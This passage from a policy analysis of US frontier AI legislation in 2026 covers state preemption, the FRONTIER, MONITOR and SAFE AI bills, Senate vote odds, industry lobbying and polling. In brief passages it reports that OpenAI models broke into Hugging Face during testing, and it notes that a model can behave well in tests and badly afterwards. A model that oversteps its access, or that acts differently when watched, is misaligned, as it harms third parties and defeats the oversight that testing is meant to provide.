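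Neither case involves a frontier safety law, and neither has settled whether states may regulate AI developers. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

The order doesn't seem to have deterred many legislators either. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked for a veto. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July.

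### From the March framework to the Great American AI Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the legislative recommendations the order had called for. The framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection". CCIA's president said it showed how urgent it was to advance American leadership in AI, but warned that overly restrictive rules might invite legal challenges.

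CCIA's case for preemption is mainly about cost. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the total rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA's complaint about the number of state laws is easier to accept. Its analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and a small company may struggle to keep track of them all. Frontier developers have less reason to complain, because the three laws that apply to them are so similar.

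Some opponents of the moratorium were willing to accept preemption if it came with federal duties. The clearest example is Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the vote against the moratorium and less than six months later announced a plan for a single federal rulebook, which she contrasted with "AI amnesty" (*Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). According to the law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, her plan would include evaluations triggered by what a model can do, but the bill was unlikely to advance in its current form.

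The most serious attempt at a trade came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium. According to Bullock, he spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

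In return for preemption, the draft would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with wording partly copied from California's SB 53. It would also have turned the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (then called CAISI), into something close to a regulator, with $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. The centre would have licensed private auditors, set rules on their conflicts of interest and revoked the licences of bad auditors.

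Bullock thinks the draft's federal licensing of auditors would improve on the Illinois audits. Illinois requires only "generally accepted" standards and gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules, so auditors can compete for clients by being undemanding. A federally licensed auditor that did this would risk losing its licence. The draft would have done better than the state laws on independence and access, but it did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate, so it created no clear power to stop a model.

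In exchange, the proposal would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could override all three frontier laws. Bullock expects that courts would have gone further, because they tend to look at what a state law does and not only its label. When California banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely, the Supreme Court treated the ban as a regulation of slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow. By the same logic, a state rule on child safety in chatbots might count as a rule on development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

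He called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He thought overriding only the three frontier laws in exchange for strong federal equivalents would have been a reasonable compromise. He was more concerned that the draft would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and the political case for regulation may be stronger.

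### How the terms changed

The sponsors soon narrowed the trade. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only frontier developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, the bill's preemption clause targeted laws like the three state frontier statutes and would leave use-based rules and laws protecting minors in place. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws.

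| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, with more exemptions, for five years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors |
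| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus an emergency power to halt a model |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not released by 29 November |

### Obstacle or bargaining chip?

Preemption can be seen as purely an obstacle, since it would remove the only binding rules and delay oversight. That accurately describes the moratorium. It also fits the December order, which was meant to weaken state laws immediately and left any federal replacement to Congress. Bullock's worry about the Great American AI Act is a subtler version of this view. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so a deal made in 2026 could leave the country with 2026's rules long after they become inadequate.

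The damage has so far been small, which weakens this reading. All three frontier laws are still on the books, and two of them came after the December order or in the same month. The threat of preemption may have had less visible effects, such as leading legislators to soften bills or never introduce them, but there are other possible explanations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state proposals failed to gain support while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Ordinary lobbying and doubts about the bills themselves could explain that without any threat from Washington.

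On the other reading, industry and its Republican allies will accept a federal standard in exchange for preemption. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise. The changes in the federal proposals fit this reading well. After preemption without federal rules failed, Obernolte moved from a moratorium to a draft with licensed auditors. The FRONTIER Act then added a power to halt a model, which none of the state laws contains. If oversight has to pass all five tests, protecting the existing state laws will never be enough, and a federal compromise could supply what they lack.

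But preemption mattered less than the bargaining story suggests. Trahan named Mythos as her reason for joining, and fear of a powerful model might have led to a bill without any preemption fight. In June the administration also used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. After that, a developer could reasonably want a federal statute to protect it from improvised federal orders as well as from state laws. The trade also failed to win over the groups it was supposed to satisfy. The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the July bill, although that version would still have overridden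 stronger state laws.

The two readings are compatible. The attempt to preempt state laws has probably helped federal legislation a little, but only because it failed. Preemption is a useful bargaining chip only while states have, or seem likely to pass, laws that companies want to escape. Had the moratorium succeeded, companies would have had little reason to accept federal audits, and the drafters in Congress would have had no SB 53 to copy.

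### Preemption in December 2026

Congress could still preempt state AI laws, but in a weaker form. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and a return to the 2025 moratorium looks very unlikely there. The leading House bill is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. Republicans can still demand preemption in return for their votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60. Trump can also veto a bill that leaves too much power with the states.

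A federal floor may also be of little use to the companies that wanted preemption, since they would still have to follow every stricter state law. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter. That is easy when comparing deadlines for reporting incidents, where New York's is shorter than California's, but harder when a state law has faster reporting and a federal law has better auditors. If companies conclude that a floor leaves them with the same mix of state laws plus a federal regulator, they may prefer no bill, which would weaken the case that preemption helps a federal law pass.

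There is perhaps a 10% chance that a federal statute or a court blocks the Illinois audits before they start on 1 January 2028. A federal statute that blocked them would probably require audits of its own, although those might start later. There is perhaps also about a 10% chance that Illinois itself postpones or softens the requirement, as Colorado did with its law. That leaves roughly an 80% chance that the requirement takes effect on time.

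## Could Congress pass a binding frontier AI law in 2027 or 2028?

Congress could pass a binding frontier AI law by the end of 2028, but it probably won't. The chance is a little under one in four, and the chance of a law that lets somebody stop a model is about one in six. Because the main duties would take a year or more to begin after a law passed, the chance of having oversight that meets all five tests by the end of 2028 is closer to one in twenty. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms made it much easier to get a bill through the House. It helped less in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and hardly improved the odds of the president signing one.

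By early December 2026 there were three serious bills: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. All three expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

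### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place more duties on larger developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents to the government within 72 hours. If the company had also spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years, it would need a public safety framework and a yearly outside audit of whether it follows that framework. A company that had spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation.

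The licensed verifier would have a harder job than an auditor in Illinois, because it would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough as well as whether the company follows them. Under the bill, precautions are good enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, because a model expected to bring large gains in medicine could meet it while carrying a risk that nobody would accept from a power station.

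Verifiers would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold a bad report. The company would still choose and pay its verifier, but the under secretary would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had caught the fault and the company had failed to fix it.

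The July text adds no liability for developers, and it shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, since few insurers would cover a small auditing firm against a billion-dollar disaster. But this shield leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work.

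If a verifier found a fault, the company would have 14 days to describe in writing how it would respond. The bill sets no specific penalty for a company that describes a fix but never makes it. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison. Covering internal use is important because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, not after a release. However, an order could not recall model weights that people had already downloaded.

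Safety and auditing groups preferred the July bill to the June draft of the Great American AI Act, though several wanted further changes, according to statements collected by Capitol Releases. Hashim and colleagues consider Trahan's November revision the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require independent verification organisations to test advanced models, and developers would need approval before releasing them. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill would meet the test of stopping power more fully than the FRONTIER Act, since a model would stay off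 the market until it was approved. However, a rule that applied only to releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

The SAFE AI Act is sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties and a "floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

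The draft goes further than the other bills in two ways. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which seems to cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. It would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

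All of these bills would be binding if enacted, and none is in force, so the table leaves out those two tests.

| Bill | Independent checker | Access to models | Power to delay or stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Mostly; it needs a federal licence, but the developer hires it | Yes | Yes, in emergencies | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Private verification organisations | Through those organisations | Yes, for dangerous models | Kept |
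| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Through those organisations | Yes; approval before release | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes; government evaluators | Yes; evaluators work inside the companies | Yes; release blocks and emergency orders | Kept |

The SAFE draft does best on the tests because it would not let developers choose their own evaluators. But it would require the most from the government, whose testing centre is small and poorly funded. All the bills give the Commerce Department final authority, so none would create a regulator independent of the president.

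### The case against, and the reply

Opponents' most serious worry is China, because an American licensing rule would not slow a Chinese laboratory that trains and uses its models at home. If approval delayed every American release by six weeks, Chinese developers would have six more weeks to catch up each time. Supporters of regulation also take this worry seriously. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte promised rules that would keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

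Opponents can also point to the weaknesses of current testing. Auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception by a company, and a model can behave well in a test and badly afterwards. A regulator relying on such tests would block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones, and its approval might make customers less careful. Standards written in 2027 could be out of date before they took effect.

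Heavy regulation may also protect the large companies it is supposed to restrain, because Google can afford a compliance department more easily than a smaller challenger can. Critics could cite OpenAI's support for regulation as evidence. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory third-party reviews.

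The objection about smaller companies is weak against the FRONTIER Act, which requires audits only after $1 billion of spending. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, cited that threshold as a reason to support the bill. The objection is stronger against a licensing system, where a smaller company could lose months waiting for approval.

Supporters can reply that companies already rely on the same immature tests when they decide whether to release a model. A law would change who sees the results and who makes the decision. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, complaining that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models could do. They asked for compulsory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than the companies.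 This is a good argument for audits and incident reports, which are useful even when the tests are poor. It is less convincing for licensing, where a wrong test result leads directly to a wrong decision.

The reply to concerns about China is that developers already face federal interference, but without rules. A commentary from the legal research group LawAI criticised the government for using legally questionable powers that were never designed for frontier AI and for giving the affected company no due process. Under the July FRONTIER text, the president and federal agencies could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure, which gives the company a hearing and access to a court. The bill would also require large developers to explain how they protect their model weights from theft. Stealing those weights could be the quickest way for a foreign rival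 to catch up. Competition with China is therefore a good reason to keep reviews short, but a weak reason to avoid outside checks altogether.

### From committee to the president's desk

A House bill normally starts in committee. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending. The chair of Energy and Commerce, Republican Brett Guthrie, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". (A separate bill, described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers to be able to shut their models down.)

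The main difficulty for AI bills in 2026 was reaching the House floor. Members had introduced dozens of bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The majority party's leaders largely control which bills get a vote, and on 16 September Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to them (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

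The midterms changed this step the most. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor in both chambers. Senator Ted Cruz, who promoted the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, who helped defeat the moratorium, is in line to replace him.

But Democrats do not agree on a bill. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a "plethora" of proposals a month before the election. One of the most ambitious comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Members who want these measures may see the FRONTIER Act as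 a concession to industry. House Democrats will probably pass a bill, but they could spend much of 2027 agreeing on what it should contain.

A bill would be harder to pass in the Senate, where it would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats before the election, so Democrats would have needed to gain 13 to reach 60 on their own. They will still need Republican votes, because a licensing system has too little to do with spending or revenue to pass as a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority.

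Some Republican senators want a law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. At about the same time, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that the draft would also override state laws, which many Democrats will resist. The Republican leader, John Thune, was discussing a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but in October Hashim and Irwin thought the two were a long way from a deal.

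Negotiators could also reach 60 votes by weakening the bill. CSIS found that the states passed only modest frontier bills, and the Senate could easily do the same. Lawmakers already have a weak draft, which Anthropic circulated to them and which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. Such a law could be binding and still fail the test of stopping power.

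Any bill that Congress passes in 2027 or 2028 will go to President Trump, whose term runs until 20 January 2029. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described Trump as resisting calls for greater oversight, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Congress overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, on the annual defence bill.

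Trump might still sign a frontier AI bill. Each of the three bills would give his Commerce Secretary new powers, and the September accord allows for turning its measures into law. The MONITOR Act would be the hardest for him to accept, because he expressly refused to authorise mandatory licensing in his June order. A modest bill attached to defence spending would be the easiest, since a veto would hold up the rest of the package.

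### The record of technology bills

Roughly 2% of bills introduced in recent Congresses have become law, but that figure is too low for this forecast. Members introduce many bills they don't expect to pass, and some bills that formally die become law as part of a larger bill. The forecast also counts the passage of any frontier AI bill, which is more likely than the passage of a particular one.

Congress's record on large technology bills is a better guide, and it is discouraging. In 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy bill 53 to 2, but it never reached the House floor. In 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3, and the House let it expire without a vote. Schiff (2026) admitted "We failed" when describing Congress's record on social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

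Congress has passed narrower bills. A 2024 bill requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban became law about seven weeks after its introduction, as part of a foreign aid package. In 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images published without consent.

A frontier AI bill resembles both groups. It would directly affect only a few companies, as the TikTok law did, and it has some support in both parties. But the privacy bill ran into trouble over whether to override state laws and whether individuals could sue, and the frontier bills face similar disputes over state power and liability. Large bipartisan majorities in one committee or one chamber did not settle such disputes.

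These examples are too few and too selective to give a percentage, but they suggest a starting estimate well above 2% and below even odds. There is perhaps an 80% chance that the House passes a binding frontier bill by the end of 2028. If it does, there is perhaps a 45% chance that the Senate agrees to some version, and that version would then have perhaps a 65% chance of becoming law. Together, these give about a 23% chance of a binding law. The Senate figure is the least certain, and a frightening incident could raise it quickly. If a law did pass, there is perhaps a 70% chance that it would include a power to stop a model, so the chance of a law with that power is about 16%.

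### Why the 18-month delay matters

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. If Trump signed the bill on 1 July 2027, which would be fast, the main duties would begin around 1 January 2029. That is a year after the Illinois audits are due to start and less than three weeks before the inauguration of a new president, who might postpone the duties. If he signed it in December 2028, they would begin in mid-2030.

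The FRONTIER Act would not be much quicker. Under the July text, the department would have 180 days to write its rules, and large developers would have a year to hire their first auditors. The biggest companies would not have to hire a licensed verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. If the law were signed on 1 July 2027, that deadline would probably fall at the end of 2028 or later. A version of either bill could meet all five tests by the end of 2028 only if Trump signed it early in the new Congress, so the chance is about 5%.

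The risk during such a delay depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a major incident, given that none has happened yet. At a rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of an incident during an 18-month delay is about 0.15%. At 5% a year it is about 7%, and at 10% about 15%. These figures assume a constant rate. If models become more dangerous faster than precautions improve, the risk will be higher.

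Some delay is reasonable because the department would have to consult the public on its rules, hire evaluators who could earn far more at the companies they inspect, and arrange secure access to the models. If Congress cut the wait to six months without providing the money and staff, the law might take effect before anyone could carry out the tests. The early emergency power covers part of the gap, but the Secretary could use it only after learning that a model was dangerous. Until the evaluators arrived, that information would come mostly from developers, whistleblowers and tests of whatever models companies chose to share with the department's testing centre.

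## Do industry money and public opinion move the odds?

Public opinion has made a federal frontier AI law somewhat more likely, while industry money mostly affects how demanding such a law would be. Most Americans want AI regulated, but few choose a candidate on that basis, so popular support alone will not get a bill through the Senate. The industry's campaign groups did badly in the 2026 midterms, but its lobbyists will still try to shape any bill that advances in 2027.

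### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must disclose their lobbying spending every quarter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with fourth-quarter earnings up 38% from a year earlier. The largest technology companies spend the most. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Amazon spent $17.9 million on lobbying across all issues in 2025, Google's parent Alphabet $13.1 million and Microsoft $9.4 million. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 total.

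Most of these companies increased their spending in 2026. The table combines first-quarter figures from the campaign group Tech Oversight with second-quarter figures from Issue One, a political reform group.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | About $3 million |
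| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

These six companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But the $3.6 million it spent was about 0.02% of its revenue for those six months. Companies this rich could spend far more if they thought it would help.

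The total of these sums doesn't measure spending against oversight, because disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Anthropic's subjects in the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Meta also lobbies on content moderation, digital taxes and privacy, so much of its spending has little to do with frontier AI.

Companies also lobby against each other. Nvidia wanted to sell advanced chips to China, while Anthropic has publicly supported tighter export controls. The government lifted its ban on such sales after Nvidia sharply increased its lobbying budget, but the timing doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the decision.

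New York's RAISE Act passed, but it lost its audit requirement under industry pressure, which is the clearest sign that lobbying affects frontier AI laws. This outcome is probably typical, because a company can more easily persuade legislators to remove one expensive duty than to abandon a popular bill.

### What the companies want

*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. President Trump called their appeal a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about. The companies have acted less consistently than this joint appeal suggests.

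Anthropic supports regulation more openly than its rivals. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the company has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. But the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The company may have judged that only a weak bill could win Republican votes, or it may have wanted credit for supporting regulation without accepting heavy duties. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

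OpenAI has sent more contradictory signals. One of its top executives endorsed compulsory outside audits, while its president, Greg Brockman, became one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules. The donations came from Brockman and his wife, not from OpenAI, and he withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the group. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that the group backed overriding state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard.

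Meta has been more consistent. In 2025 it and Microsoft made the moratorium on state AI laws a top priority. Meta then allocated $65 million to help elect AI-friendly state officials in 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. A company that dislikes regulation has good reason to focus on the states, because they have passed all the binding frontier AI laws so far.

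A company can have a coherent reason to ask for a slowdown while continuing at full speed. If it slows down alone, it may lose its lead to a less careful company, whereas a law would slow its competitors too. This may still seem hypocritical, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed slowing down but would not do it alone. A company that wants its competitors to slow down too should support a law with real force, so its position on specific bills is a better test of its sincerity than its speeches.

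### The campaign groups

Leading the Future, the largest super PAC on the AI industry's side, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. A super PAC is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave another $25 million. The group wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws.

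Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to defeat the industry's critics and reward its friends. The strategy depends on legislators' fear that sponsoring a bill will bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Some will never sponsor one for that reason, and the group will not have to spend anything to stop them.

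Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and campaign for stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic made much larger gifts to the associated nonprofit on the condition that it not use them for elections. Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

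AI-focused super PACs that want regulation had outspent those on the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million as of 6 November 2026, according to Gage. Gage's total was $72.3 million, while another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, put the total at $79 million.

The most expensive contest was the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, which showed that Leading the Future could help beat a candidate, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

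The groups then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In one of these, the Senate race in South Carolina, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

| Group | What it wants | Main funders | General election results |
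|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost all three competitive races |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Regulation of AI and data centres | Democratic Party donors | All six of its targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | To make AI money "politically toxic" | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | All five of its targets lost |

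Party explains most of the lopsided results in the last column. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nearly all the defeated targets were Republicans. Public First's results are the most useful evidence because it supported candidates from both parties for the same reason. If support for AI safety had been decisive, its Republicans should have done well too. The main exception is Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost and whom Guardrails Alliance had opposed, but one race is not enough to show that the group's money worked.

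Win rates can also mislead when a group backs many safe candidates. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the bill to require a kill switch in AI models.

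Still, the results matter because Leading the Future's strategy depends on fear. A legislator considering an AI bill in 2025 had reason to worry about a group with $100 million. In 2027 the same legislator will know that the group lost its competitive races, that opponents can attack candidates for taking its money, and that groups on the other side will help pay for a defence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The effect may not last, because Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

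### What the public wants

The best recent evidence on public opinion about the pace of AI is a survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly". The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

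Support for independent checking was highest in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in July for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. In a Harvard and Harris poll covered by MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

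These results show broad support for outside checks, but they don't show which kind people would choose. "Independent safety standards" could describe either the White House accord or a licensing system that can stop a release. Someone who supports the first may oppose the second, especially after hearing what it would cost.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals more directly with who should do the checking. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry were the top choice, picked by 48%, while 33% picked a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration and 21% picked AI companies. On this evidence, private verification organisations of the kind in the FRONTIER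 and MONITOR Acts may win public support more easily than the government evaluators in the SAFE AI draft.

People can distrust the companies as regulators and still believe their warnings. Hashim and colleagues cite a September poll in which 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Someone who believes a company's warning about its own product has good reason to want an outsider to inspect it.

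### How wording changes the results

Some polls ask people to choose between goals and others let them endorse several. In *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation when asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" AP-NORC instead asked people to rate each goal separately. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A politician who read only the first poll could miss that many people want both.

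Poll answers also change when the question mentions other countries. In a Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow AI development if that might mean falling behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the American lead. Because the public is divided on competition with China but not on safety, opponents of a bill will try to make the debate about China, and supporters will try to keep it on safety.

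CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed pause is therefore less likely to win public support than audits and reviews before release.

Poll results may even depend on who is interviewed. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's poll two weeks later, 64% of all adults said the same. Differences in wording or sampling could explain the gap, so it isn't good evidence of a sudden change in opinion.

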